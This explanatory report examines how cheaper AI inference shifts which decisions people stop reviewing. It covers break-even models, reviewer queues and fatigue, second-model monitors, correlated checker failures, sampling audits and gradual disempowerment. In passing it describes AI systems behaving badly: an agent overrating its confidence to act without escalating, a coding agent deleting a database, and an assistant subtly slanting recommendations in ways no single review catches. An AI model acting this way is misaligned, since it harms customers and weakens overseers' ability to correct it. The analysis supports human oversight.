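# How falling inference prices change which decisions humans stop reviewing

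## What inference costs and what human review is

Inference is running a trained AI model to get an output. Sellers charge for it by the token, a unit of text about three-quarters of a word long. The price of a token has fallen steeply since 2020, when OpenAI began selling access to its language model GPT-3, so people can hand more decisions to machines for almost nothing. Checking those decisions costs as much as it did before, because the price of an hour of a person's attention has not fallen.

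Delegation means having an AI system make a decision or take an action that a person would otherwise have handled or left undone. An email sorter, for example, sends each incoming message to a model, which returns a label such as "invoice" or "junk", and software files the message accordingly. A refund bot reads a customer's complaint and either refunds the money or refuses. A coding agent carries out a programming task by calling a model repeatedly, editing files and running commands along the way. Delegated work is often work that people would have left undone, since many never sorted their email at all.

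The three differ in their stakes, meaning how much harm an error does, to whom, and whether anyone can undo it. A small task can still have high stakes. The sorter handles a newsletter and a court summons for the same fraction of a cent, but misfiling the summons could do great harm, while misfiling the newsletter wastes a minute of its owner's time. A wrongly refused refund hurts a customer who had no say in how the company set up the bot. Anyone can rename a variable that a coding agent named badly, but nobody can restore a customer database that it deleted without a backup.

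A model of GPT-3.5's quality (the level of the first ChatGPT) cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and 7 cents in October 2024, according to Stanford figures in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. If each message and its sorting instructions total 500 tokens, the sorter's cost for a thousand messages fell from $10 to 3.5 cents. A person who spends ten seconds checking each label would need nearly three hours for the batch in either year.

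### Forms of review

Human review means a person examining a particular machine decision, before or after it takes effect, with the power to change it. Writing a refund bot's rules doesn't count, and neither does looking at a monthly chart of refunds paid.

The strictest form is prior approval, where nothing happens until a person agrees. The coding agent asks before each command, or a clerk confirms each refund. Someone can also check a decision after it takes effect, which works for a refund but not for the deleted database. In a sampling audit, staff review a random subset of decisions, such as one refund in fifty, to estimate the error rate and find systematic faults, but nearly all individual errors remain uncorrected. People may also review only the cases that a rule or the model flags as large or doubtful. If the rule flags refunds over $200, a mistaken $40 refund goes through when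 the model is confident about it. The last option is no review, which is probably normal for an email sorter until its owner looks for a missing message.

Two numbers help in comparing these arrangements. The review rate is the share of machine decisions that a person examines, and the detection rate is the share of wrong or dangerous decisions that the reviewer catches among those reviewed. If errors are as common among the reviewed decisions as among the rest, multiplying the two gives the share of all errors that people catch. Suppose a company's staff examine a tenth of its refunds and spot half of the mistakes in front of them. They catch 5% of all mistakes. A company whose staff approve every single refund, but notice only one mistake in twenty, also catches 5%. What the second company has is nominal review, which takes place on paper and detects few errors. (Good flagging beats this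 arithmetic, because it puts more than a fair share of the errors in front of the reviewer.)

A machine check is an automated test or a second AI model that examines a decision in place of a person or alongside one. Unlike human review, it gets cheaper as inference does. OpenAI's coding tool Codex has a mode called Auto-review, in which a second model examines the main agent's actions and blocks many of the high-risk ones, so the user doesn't have to approve each step. In July 2026 OpenAI switched Auto-review to a newer, cheaper model and expected the cost of the check to drop about tenfold, according to a post on its developer forum, *Announcing a major Price drop for 5.6 Terra and Luna*.

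### List prices

"The price of inference" can mean at least four things, and they have moved at very different speeds.

The simplest measure of inference cost is the list price, which a seller posts for each model. It is usually lower for input (the text a customer sends) than for output (the text the model returns). *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) compares GPT-3's price of $60 per million tokens in June 2020 with the 10 cents Google charged for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much better model, in February 2025, a 600-fold fall in under five years.

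On July 30, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model of its new family, would cost 80% less, and the mid-sized Terra 20% less. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) noted that the family was only three weeks old and that cheap Chinese open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) had put OpenAI under pressure. More cuts followed, and the blogger Max Woolf collected them in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (2026). The table gives OpenAI's list prices from Woolf's timeline, in dollars per million tokens, with input first and output second. The September figures for Luna and Sol are for their GPT-6 versions.

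| OpenAI model | Late June 2026 | July 30 | August 21 | Late September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna (small) | 1.00 / 6.00 | 0.20 / 1.20 | 0.20 / 1.20 | 0.10 / 0.50 |
| Sol (large) | 5.00 / 30.00 | 5.00 / 30.00 | 4.00 / 20.00 | 2.00 / 10.00 |
| Astra (largest) | not yet released | not yet released | not yet released | 10.00 / 50.00 |

Prices for the top models held or rose between June and September. OpenAI's highest price in the table went from $5 to $10 per million input tokens because the company added a bigger model above Sol. Anthropic charged the same for Fable 5.1 as for Fable 5, $10 for input and $50 for output, although it cut the fee for reused text by three-quarters. Du found a similar split over a longer period. The price of cheap models halved about every 1.1 years and that of mid-range models every 1.55 years, while flagship prices showed no steady trend. Those fits are loose,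 and Du sorted models into tiers partly by price, so a flagship that became cheap would drop out of the flagship tier. But a cruder comparison agrees with them. On a blend of three parts input to one part output, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens when it came out in March 2023 and Astra cost $20 in September 2026, so the price of the best model roughly halved in three and a half years.

However, the higher price of the best model buys only a short lead in performance. According to Woolf, GPT-6.1 Sol, released on September 29 at $2 and $10, performs about as well as Astra, which came out less than four weeks earlier at five times the price.

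### Price at fixed performance

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, measured how fast the price of a given level of ability falls. It took a benchmark score that an older model had achieved and found the successively cheaper models that matched it. In March 2023, reaching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions required GPT-4 itself, at $37.50. By December 2024, Microsoft's small model Phi 4 did better for 12 cents. On the fitted trend, the price of reaching that score falls by a factor of 40 each year.

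Across six benchmarks and various performance thresholds, inference prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year. The fastest declines came in the last year of the data, which end in February 2025, so Epoch AI was unsure they would continue.

This is the relevant measure for the email sorter because sorting email does not get harder from year to year, so its owner can keep switching to the cheapest model that is good enough. Prices fall much less for a software team that always wants the strongest coding agent.

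### Average price paid

A third measure is what buyers pay per token across all the models they use. Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending, computes this for American businesses from their spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* put the figure at 68 cents per million tokens in September 2026, down 41% from $1.15 in March. Six weeks later, Phillips (2026) reported in *The AI boom has a new complication* that it had fallen 48% from a late-February peak of $1.22, to about 63 cents. On November 11, Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian (2026), reported in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that it had fallen a further 21% over the previous month, but didn't give the price in cents.

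Other price series also fell. Phillips reported that an index from the data firm Silicon Data dropped from $2.07 in late May to under a dollar in October. Salas, in *LLM Token Expenditure Index*, describes the index as a weighted average over more than 400 models. On OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to models from dozens of companies, the average price per token fell 84% between early January and late November, according to its *State of AI 2026* (2026). The most recent monthly figure is a 39% drop from October to November, reported in EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026).

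The price levels are less certain than the trend. Each series covers a different mix of models and buyers, and Ramp has separately published an average of 72 cents for April, which seems inconsistent with an index of $1.15 in March.

Average prices can also fall when list prices hardly move. *OpenRouter in November 2026* (2026), from the small price-tracking site overfeed.news, found that 309 of 374 paid models on OpenRouter kept the same price all month. There were 129 cuts and 123 rises. Much of November's drop in the average therefore probably came from what people bought. Part of this is trading down to cheaper models. Ramp has heard from businesses that set company-wide defaults to keep employees off the most expensive ones. Another part is caching. An agent sends its whole history back to the model at every step, and sellers store the part they have already processed and charge little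 for reusing it. On OpenRouter, a fresh input token costs nearly eight times as much as a cached one. Caching helps explain why businesses on Ramp paid an average of $1.42 per million tokens in April for GPT-5.5, which lists at $5 for input and $30 for output.

### Cost per finished task

The cost of a task depends on how many tokens it uses as well as the price per token, and agents use far more tokens per task than a person chatting with a model. On OpenRouter, the average request from an agent carried 86,200 tokens in October, against about 3,500 for a request from what the company classifies as a human user. Agents paid less per token, at 12 cents per million compared with 41 cents for human users in the week of November 9. Multiplying these figures gives a cost of about one cent for an agent's request and a seventh of a cent for a human's, and an agent may make many requests before it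 finishes a task.

OpenAI, by contrast, stresses that each generation of its models since GPT-5 has aimed to do longer tasks with fewer tokens (*The builder's guide to GPT‑5.6*, 2026). On benchmarks that OpenAI cited, Luna did the work of year-old frontier models for about 6% of the cost per task, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Responds to AI Cost Pressure With Deep GPT-5.6 Price Cuts*. A seller's benchmarks are not a neutral sample of work, but the two trends are compatible, because a given task can get cheaper while people hand over bigger ones. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, would like to charge businesses for completed work instead of tokens, Roytburg (2026) reported in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*. Buyers could then directly compare the price of settling a refund, for example, with the cost of having someone check it.

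Inference prices may not keep falling. The cost of renting the chips that run the models rose in 2026 while token prices plunged. Phillips (2026) concluded in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that the industry was selling AI at a growing loss, partly because of a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's introductory price for Gemini 3.7 Flash is scheduled to double on January 1, 2027, according to PYMNTS.

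### The hypothesis and its rivals

When a model call was expensive, it made sense mainly for important tasks, and a few minutes of checking added little to the total cost. At a hundredth of a cent per call, it makes sense even for tasks too minor for anyone to check. This suggests the hypothesis that falling inference prices shift delegation from a few important tasks that someone reviews to many small tasks that nobody reviews, and that in some places people also stop reviewing important decisions without anyone deciding that they should. The first part follows almost directly from the prices, especially since they have fallen fastest for the models that do small jobs. The second part is a claim about how people and organizations behave, and it is more worrying and much harder to establish.

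Falling prices are one of several possible explanations for why people stop reviewing decisions. People may instead stop because models have become more reliable, and would have stopped even at the old prices. Models improved over the same years in which they became cheap, so usage figures alone can't separate these two explanations.

Cheaper inference might instead increase oversight. If a second model can check every action for a tenth of what it used to cost, people can spend their limited hours on the cases it flags. How well this works depends on which errors the second model misses.

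Another view is that little has been lost. Nobody reviewed the sorting of most email before, because either nobody sorted it or a fixed rule did. In such cases, the review rate falls only because machines make more decisions, while people examine as many as before. Where review of something important did disappear, a manager may have weighed the costs and removed it on purpose, perhaps wrongly, rather than let it lapse.

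Much of the disagreement turns on how review shrinks in a given case. There are four routes:

- People delegate new decisions that nobody reviews from the start, as with the email sorter.
- Machine output outgrows the reviewers. If coding agents triple the number of changes to a program and the team stays the same size, its members must skim, fall behind or let some changes through unread.
- Machine checks replace people, as when a user of Codex turns on Auto-review and stops approving commands.
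- Review continues in form but catches little, because the reviewer has got used to a system that is nearly always right, or has no time to do more than click "approve".

One workplace can go through several of these in turn. For example, a company might have clerks approve each refund that a bot proposes. It opens the bot to more customers, the queue grows, and the clerks begin to approve refunds without reading them. A year later someone notices that the clerks almost never overrule the bot, takes this as proof that the bot is reliable, and gives their job to a second model.

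## Economic models of when human review is worth paying for

A company that employs clerks to check a refund bot can compare their wages with the losses they prevent. The simple model below was developed for this report. It leaves out much, including most of what goes wrong in practice, but it shows where the price of inference does and doesn't matter.

### The break-even condition

Suppose a model gets some share of its decisions wrong, and each wrong decision causes a loss. A reviewer catches some of the errors and puts them right at no further cost. Without review, the expected cost of a decision is the price of the call plus the error rate times the loss. With review, the company pays for the call and the reviewer, but bears the loss only from the errors that the reviewer misses. The price of the call appears on both sides and cancels, so review pays when

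error rate × detection rate × loss > cost of review.

Reviewing a decision is worth its cost when the loss from an error would exceed the break-even loss, which is the cost of review divided by the product of the error rate and the detection rate.

A model call with 1,500 input tokens and 100 output tokens cost about 5.1 cents at GPT-4's launch price ($30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens). At the $0.20 and $1.20 that OpenAI set for GPT-5.6 Luna in July 2026, the same call costs 0.042 cents. Thirty seconds of review costs 30 cents in both cases, assuming the reviewer costs $36 an hour. If the model errs on 2% of refund decisions and the reviewer catches half of the errors, review is worth paying for only when a mistake would cost the company more than $30, at either inference price.

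Human review used to cost six times as much as the AI call it checked and now costs about 700 times as much, at 30 cents for a call that costs less than a twentieth of a cent. Under this model, that ratio has no bearing on whether the review is worth paying for, so a manager who budgets for review as a percentage of AI spending would mistakenly cut it as prices fell. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), which models the adoption of language models in security operations, similarly points to accuracy and the cost of correcting errors, rather than the model's price, as the decisive factors.

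*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) applies a version of this condition separately to each field that software reads from a document. It replaces the detection rate with the error rate that remains after review, which can include mistakes the reviewer introduces. A person should check a field if its probability of being correct is below 1 − (error rate after review) − (cost of review ÷ loss from an error). When the loss is smaller than the cost of review, no error rate justifies a check. For example, if misfiling a newsletter wastes ten cents' worth of its owner's time, a 30-cent check isn't worth it even if the software misfiles every newsletter. The formula also implies that a company shouldn't use the same confidence cutoff for every field, since an error in a payment amount can cost far more than one in a postal code.

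*Act or Escalate?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to an agent that decides when to call a person. If the person is always right, the agent should act alone only when its chance of being right is at least 1 − (cost of escalating ÷ cost of a wrong action). For a 30-cent escalation and a $3,000 mistake, the cutoff is 99.99%. An agent that overrates its accuracy by half a percentage point would act alone even when its true chance of being right is 99.49%, risking an expected loss of about $15 to save 30 cents. Flagging by the model's own confidence is therefore weakest where stakes are high, because the cutoff is so close to 100% that even a small calibration error can exceed the remaining margin for error.

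### What cheap calls change

Cheaper model calls make some decisions worth delegating for the first time. Suppose correct sorting is worth one cent per message to the owner, and the 2% of messages that are missorted cost ten cents each. At GPT-4's launch price, sorting a message lost more than four cents. At Luna's price it gains about three-quarters of a cent, and a 30-cent human check would cost forty times that gain. However far inference prices fall, the check will cost more than the sorting is worth, so the task goes from not being done to being done without review. If a firm checks all 1,000 of its important machine decisions each month and then adds 99,000 of this kind, its review rate drops from 100% to 1%, even though it still checks the original 1,000.

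Cheap model drafts can lead to more human review when the work is expensive. *GDPval* (2025) analyzed 220 professional tasks using a routine where an expert asks a model for a draft, reviews it, tries again if it is poor, and does the job unaided if no draft is satisfactory. Even with an expert reading every output, the routine could save time and money compared with experts working alone, because review costs little compared with hours of skilled labor.

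Cheaper calls also let a company get a lower error rate for the same budget. If it can get a model that errs 0.2% of the time for what it used to pay for one that errs 2% of the time, the break-even loss rises from $30 to $300, so by this arithmetic the company should stop reviewing the refund with $40 at stake. But the company has to know that the error rate is 0.2%, and the reviewers' corrections may have been its main source for that number. If it stops all checking, it won't notice when the rate goes back up.

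A machine check has a similar effect. Suppose a second model catches 80% of the errors for a fraction of a cent. About 0.4% of the decisions that pass are then wrong, and the break-even loss for an additional human check is $150. If the second model has removed the easy errors, so that a person catches only a quarter of the rest, the break-even loss rises to $300. In either case, the machine check replaces human review for a wide range of decisions.

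### When reviewers run out of time

In a busy team, the cost of a reviewer's half-minute varies, because every minute spent on one decision delays the others. The break-even condition treats this cost as fixed.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a reviewer who glances at each AI draft, estimates the risk that it contains an error, and decides how long to spend on it. The reviewer finds the most errors in the first minutes of checking. The best policy is to pass a draft unread if its risk is below a threshold equal to the cost of reviewer time divided by the product of the reviewer's skill and the loss from an undetected error. As the queue gets more congested, reviewer time becomes more costly and the threshold rises.

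In Bartolucci and Vivo's worked example, the same team receives the same number of drafts per hour in two situations, but more of the drafts are risky in one of them. In the riskier situation, the cost of reviewer time triples and the threshold for review rises from a 10.6% chance of error to 32.9%. A draft with a 30% chance of containing an error is therefore checked in the less risky situation but not in the riskier one. The reviewers are busy only 62% of the time, so they don't skip the draft because they are overloaded, nor because they are careless or tired. Bartolucci and Vivo chose the parameters for illustration, but the direction of the change follows from the model's structure.

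AI drafts shorten the queue only if reviewing them, plus the expected time spent repairing errors that escape review, takes sufficiently less time than doing the work by hand. In another of their examples, a task takes an average of an hour by hand and 51 minutes with AI. The AI figure combines half an hour of review with a 15% chance of a long repair. Because an occasional long repair holds up every task behind it, tasks still wait longer with AI unless the manual team was already working at more than about 76% of its capacity.

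*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) adds reviewer fatigue. It models a guard program that scores an agent's actions for risk and sends the risky ones to a person, who becomes less reliable as requests pile up. Sending too many harmless actions makes the reviewer less likely to spot a dangerous one, so the best risk threshold for requesting review depends on how much the reviewer has already handled.

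These queue models link the two parts of the hypothesis, because small delegated decisions can weaken the review of important ones if the same people review both. This doesn't happen if the small decisions never enter the queue, or if a separate team handles the important ones. Managers can also keep the queue from growing. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer, and making the system slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers when the load exceeds it. Slowing or pausing agents gives up some of the speed the company bought them for, so managers have to be willing to let cheap capacity sit idle.

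It can also be worth reviewing some decisions that fall below the break-even loss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares the cost of reviewing an action with the expected harm from leaving it unreviewed. If actions don't affect each other, the best policy is to review everything when the harm exceeds the cost and nothing otherwise. But an agent often builds on its own earlier actions, so an error in one unreviewed step spreads to the next. The harm per action then grows with the share left unreviewed, and reviewing only some actions can be best. If harm starts at 0.3 times the review cost and spreads fairly strongly, the best policy under the formula is to review about a fifth of the actions, compared with none under the simple condition.

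### Reviewers who bear only part of the loss

In the models so far, the party that pays for the review also bears the loss. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) separates these roles. A worker chooses whether to delegate a task to AI and how hard to check the result, while the employer sees only whether the task succeeded. In this model too, the cost of running the AI doesn't affect how hard the worker checks, only whether the worker delegates at all. That choice is all or nothing, so a slightly cheaper or better AI can move a worker from doing every task by hand to delegating every task. Workers who are bad at spotting errors then delegate without checking, because for them the effort isn't worth it.

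Under the model's default settings, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. The worker gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure, while the employer gains 14 and loses 12. A worker who needs 2.5 units of effort to do the task, and who checks too poorly for checking to be worthwhile, nets 2.0 by working by hand and 3.1 by delegating without checking. Delegating this way reduces the employer's payoff from 6.75 to 4.9.

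The harm here depends on the AI being worse than the worker it replaces. If the AI also succeeded 75% of the time, the employer's payoff from unchecked delegation would rise to 7.5 and the harm would disappear. This conflict should fade for routine tasks as models improve. Conflicts with people outside the company are more persistent. When a bot wrongly refuses a refund, the customer bears a loss that the company may not count, so the company can calculate its own break-even point correctly and still review too little.

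### Catalini, Hui and Wu on the cost of verification

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the comparison to a whole economy. They give every task two costs. The cost to automate is the task's difficulty divided by the product of computing power and accumulated knowledge, so it falls as computing grows. The cost to verify is

expert's wage × feedback delay ÷ expert's experience,

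where feedback delay is the time until the true outcome reveals itself. That is milliseconds for a programming error that stops the code from compiling and years for a venture capital investment.

A task is worth automating if automating it costs less than the human wage, and people can afford to check it if checking costs less than a verification budget. These two conditions sort tasks into four zones.

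| | Affordable to check | Too costly to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Costly to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

The verifiable share is the proportion of tasks in the safe industrial zone. The "measurability gap" is the proportion of tasks that are cheap to automate minus the proportion that people can afford to check. As computing power grows without limit, the proportion that is cheap to automate approaches 100%, but the proportion people can afford to check depends on how much experience they have. That experience may shrink, because junior staff gain it by doing routine work. If AI takes over that work and nothing replaces the practice, fewer people will be able to check AI's work later. Catalini and colleagues call this the missing junior loop. They conclude that companies will find it profitable to deploy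 a growing amount of unverified work.

The direction is consistent with the break-even condition, since cheaper computing moves tasks into the automated row of the table without making them cheaper to check. The size of the runaway risk zone depends on debatable assumptions.

The feedback delay is the strangest of them. A clerk can compare a refund with the company's policy in thirty seconds, whether the customer would complain tomorrow or next year. Under the formula, a delay a hundred times as long makes the check a hundred times as expensive. Catalini and colleagues defend this by counting the verifier's liability as part of the cost, because someone who approves a long-term investment is on the hook until the outcome is known. But this moves the loss from an error into the cost of looking for it. In the break-even condition, a mistake that stays hidden for years usually does more damage,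 which is a reason to check earlier. Delay does discourage review when it makes errors harder to recognize, as it may with corporate strategy. In that case it lowers the detection rate, and it needn't do so for every slow task. (They do allow that experts can judge some slow outcomes early, and that for proofs and protein structures checking is much easier than producing the answer.)

Catalini and colleagues also set one verification budget for all tasks. With the earlier figures of a 2% error rate and a 50% detection rate, a company should be willing to pay up to one cent to check a decision with $1 at stake and up to $100 for one with $10,000 at stake. A budget that rises with the stakes would move many important tasks out of the runaway risk zone. In their discussion, they accept that the budget varies. They expect firms to hire expert checkers where the law makes failure expensive, as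 in healthcare and finance, but not where harm is diffuse. This is more plausible and less alarming than a uniform budget, although it leaves diffuse harms without expert review.

A third assumption is that only verified AI work adds to productive capacity, and that the rest is a risk or a drain on resources. This is hard to accept because it implies that an unreviewed email sorter that is right 98% of the time has no productive value.

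The gap can also be misleading. If agents can cheaply do 60% of tasks and people can afford to check 60%, the gap is zero. Yet only 30% of tasks might fall in both groups, in which case another 30% would be automated but too costly to check. Catalini and colleagues recognize this and say that the unverified tasks themselves drive the risk.

Their model penalizes machine checks for errors that the checking AI shares with the AI it checks. They assume this penalty is large rather than estimating it, so their warning about false confidence is a premise of the model, not a finding. Whether the premise is good depends on how often the two systems fail together.

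### Better machine checks and weaker human checkers

A machine check can harm human review even if it works very well. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organization that checks for errors using both people and an automated checker that occasionally breaks down. People lose skill without practice, and practice costs money because it means doing by hand what the machine could do faster. While the checker works, extra human skill prevents fewer errors if the checker is good than if it is poor. An organization that minimizes its total costs therefore invests less in people as the checker improves.

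The table gives their simulated results for three checkers of different quality, after a long period without a breakdown. The last three columns show the share of errors caught while the checker is working, at the moment it fails, and ten periods into the breakdown.

| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Checker working | Start of breakdown | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
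| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

With the best checker, the organization catches nearly every error until the checker fails, and then misses almost four in five. The organization bears the full cost of every error and foresees the loss of skill. It accepts that loss because, averaged over the periods when the checker works and when it fails, it misses only 8.8% of errors with the best checker, compared with 15.0% with the worst.

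An organization that cares about its average performance should buy the better checker and let its reviewers' skills decline. One that must never fall below a certain standard, perhaps because errors during a breakdown would be disastrous, should pay to maintain those skills. In the simulation, keeping enough skill to catch at least half of all errors during any breakdown adds about 15% to the costs of the organization with the best checker. Accepting more false alarms also helps. If reviewers reject 20% of good work instead of 5%, they catch 50.6% of errors at the start of the breakdown instead of 21.5%, with no extra training.

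The result holds only if people and machines are substitutes, so that a better machine makes human skill less useful. Some tools make that skill more useful, for instance by turning up leads that only an expert can interpret. Training exercises could also maintain the skill after routine practice ends. The simulation assumes that everyone knows when the checker has failed, but an organization would keep relying on a checker that stopped recognizing some class of error without anyone noticing. Gan and Gan also assume that errors don't become more common during breakdowns, but an attacker who could choose the moment would strike when the checker failed. As evidence, they cite colonoscopy, where doctors' unaided detection fell after AI assistance arrived, though they note that this doesn't isolate the mechanism.

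Once reviewers lose their skill, bringing review back is harder to justify because the break-even loss is higher. If 2% of decisions are wrong and each check costs 30 cents, a reviewer who detects 75% of errors is worth paying for when an error would cost more than $20. A reviewer who detects 21.5% is worth paying for only when it would cost more than about $70. A company could correctly conclude that its out-of-practice reviewers aren't worth their wages, but overlook that their skill was worth having before it stopped paying for practice.

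### Many small errors

A set of decisions can be worth checking even when an individual decision in it is not. Suppose a company makes a million machine decisions a month, 0.5% of them are wrong, and each error costs $2. The errors cost $10,000 a month, and checking every decision would cost $300,000, so the company is right not to check them all.

If the errors are independent, the company would have between 4,860 and 5,140 of them in about 95% of months, and it could budget for them as a routine loss. Suppose instead that there is a 0.5% chance that the model has misunderstood an instruction and gets every decision wrong. The expected number of errors is still 5,000 a month, but the company will have either none or a million, at a cost of $2 million. Errors that share a cause don't average out, and because many companies use the same few models, the same misunderstanding can affect all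 of them at once.

Adding a second check also helps less when both checks fail for the same reasons. Two machine checks that each miss 10% of errors will together miss 1% if their misses are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same errors. In that case, the second check adds confidence without catching any more errors. Human review can have the same problem because, as Gan and Gan point out, a human reviewer and a second model may both rely on the same incorrect reference material.

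A repeated fault is much easier to find than scattered, unrelated errors because a sampling audit needs to hit only one example. If a fault affects 0.5% of decisions, the chance that a random sample of n decisions contains none of them is 0.995 to the power n, which drops below 5% at n = 598. About 600 random checks therefore have a 95% chance of including at least one example of the fault, whether the company makes a hundred thousand decisions or a hundred million. At 30 cents each, the checks cost $180. If such a fault would cost $10,000 a month, the audit is worth doing even when the company puts the chance of having one at 2%.

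Humans can retain control even when they review a tiny share of decisions. Six hundred checks cover only 0.06% of a million decisions but can be enough to detect a common fault. Auditing a sample becomes more worthwhile as volume grows, because the losses from a shared fault increase with the number of decisions while the cost of the sample stays the same. Falling inference prices therefore strengthen the case for sampling, even as they add decisions that nobody would check individually.

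Sampling has limits, though:

- Reviewers have to recognize the fault when they meet it. If they notice it half the time, the company needs about 1,200 checks, and at one time in twenty it needs about 12,000. If they share the model's misunderstanding, no number will do.
- Rare faults escape. Finding one that affects a single decision in 100,000 takes about 300,000 checks, or $90,000, so sampling is a poor defense against a rare error that destroys a database.
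- The audit covers only the period it samples. A fault that arrives with next month's model update requires another sample next month.

Companies can measure how well reviewers recognize errors by planting known errors among the decisions under review and counting how many they catch, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends. Cheap models can also reduce the amount of human checking, but they can't replace the checking that shows whether to trust their scores. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) works out how to reach a statistically valid conclusion at the lowest cost when an AI can score items cheaply and a person can check selected ones. The procedure requires knowing how the AI's scores relate to the truth. When nobody knows, it begins with a pilot batch that both the AI and people have scored.

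### Low-stakes decisions

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2021 that it may be acceptable not to catch individual errors in low-stakes situations, which he defined as those where a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage. Developers can then let the AI make mistakes, collect data on what it did and retrain it before the damage adds up.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) uses this argument and restates its formal version. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can cost compared with the best alternative, and let k be the number of decisions the system makes before retraining takes account of the first. A situation is low-stakes if ρ times k is small relative to everything at stake. With a perfect training objective, the total shortfall compared with a fully aligned system over T decisions is then at most on the order of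 ρk√T. The square root means that the shortfall grows more slowly than the number of decisions. If the system makes a hundred times as many, the bound on the total rises only tenfold, and the bound on the average shortfall per decision falls by a factor of ten. (The mathematics guarantees this only for a well-behaved class of learning problems that doesn't include training neural networks, so for real models it is a reasonable hope.)

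Under this argument, the email sorter's growing volume is harmless only if there is feedback on its output. If nobody ever looks at that output and no corrections reach the people who maintain the sorter, k has no limit and small errors accumulate indefinitely. The debate proposal removes the need for a person to approve each action, but two AI systems still argue over every answer and action, with retraining at regular intervals. It also confines the research agent it covers to an offline data center that developers regularly reset.

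The best objection is that some errors look fine one at a time. A training signal can correct only what the judge recognizes as wrong. An assistant that slightly favors one supplier in each of ten thousand purchasing recommendations may never make one that a reviewer would reject. Nor may an agent whose research summaries are all true but slant one way ever write a summary that a reviewer would reject. Christiano recognized that a situation could deteriorate in many tiny pieces that people don't understand, and the debate sketch acknowledges that its checks might miss "individually innocuous but cumulatively harmful errors". A random sample has the same weakness if reviewers judge each item separately. Comparing totals, such as how much business each supplier gets, isn't human review in the strict sense, but it can reveal errors that such review can't.

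### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) take the worry about accumulation much further, to what they call gradual disempowerment. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well because they depended on people's labor, taxes and participation. If AI replaces people in one role after another, this dependence disappears, and anyone who holds back is at a competitive disadvantage. Even if no AI seizes power, a long series of delegations, each sensible to whoever made it, could leave people unable to influence the institutions that govern them.

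Falling inference prices would speed this up by making more of those delegations worthwhile. But the number of delegated decisions is a poor measure of lost influence, since a million sorted emails may matter less than one government budget. The argument is persuasive where delegated decisions determine who gets money, information or authority, and where people lose the ability to contest them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways AI could cause catastrophe, adds that people are permanently disempowered only if they lose effective influence and have no realistic means of regaining it, so dependence on AI or a temporary loss of control isn't enough.

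Probably the best objection comes from Jedlička (2026), who argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the problem but leave out feedback that would slow it down. People interpret what is happening to them, organize, and fight over it, and Jedlička finds it implausible that a society would slide into catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Unions, courts, voters and angry customers give institutions reasons to restore human review that don't appear in an economic model of its cost. The objection shows that the outcome isn't inevitable, but not that the opposition would win, or that it would form around harms too small and scattered for anyone to notice.

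Opponents who won the work back would also need people who can do it. In Gan and Gan's simulation, skills recover fairly well. The organization that had let its skills decline trails the others by 53 percentage points when its checker fails, and by about 6 after ten periods of rebuilding. But that organization immediately notices the failure and starts training.

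## What people and firms delegate as prices fall

Cheaper calls should lead people and firms to delegate tasks too small for anyone to check, as the email sorter calculation implies. The size of this effect depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in use when the price changes by 1%. If a 1% price cut raises use by 0.5%, the elasticity is 0.5 (strictly −0.5, but economists often drop the sign).

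Most public argument about AI and elasticity is about money. When elasticity is above 1, use grows faster than the price falls, so buyers spend more in total. This is called the Jevons paradox, after the 19th-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines increased demand for coal. Investors watch for it because it affects whether selling cheap tokens can pay for data centers.

When inference prices fall, the same number of reviewers face more machine output if the elasticity of demand is anywhere above zero, even if it is below 1. At a constant elasticity, a 90% fall in price multiplies use by 10 to the power of the elasticity. Use roughly doubles at an elasticity of 0.29, rises tenfold at 1 and rises about 160-fold at 2.2. The elasticity figures for AI cover at least that range.

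### Estimates from 2025

The lowest figure comes from *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), in which a 1% higher cost for a task was associated with 0.29% less use. The report covers a million requests that customers sent to Anthropic's Claude models in August 2025 through the company's API, which lets software call a model directly. It matches each request to a work task from O*NET, a US government catalogue of occupations, and compares each task's cost with how often it appears. The 0.29% figure controls for the type of occupation and how people usually work with Claude on the task. Without those controls, expensive tasks were more common, largely because programming is both expensive and popular.

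Appel and colleagues call their analysis of cost and use preliminary, and cost explained only 2.5% of the variation in use that remained after controls. A bigger problem is that no price changed. Some tasks cost more than others because they took more tokens, so the estimate compares long tasks with short ones. It also measures each task's share of use, which would stay the same if a price cut doubled the use of Claude for every task.

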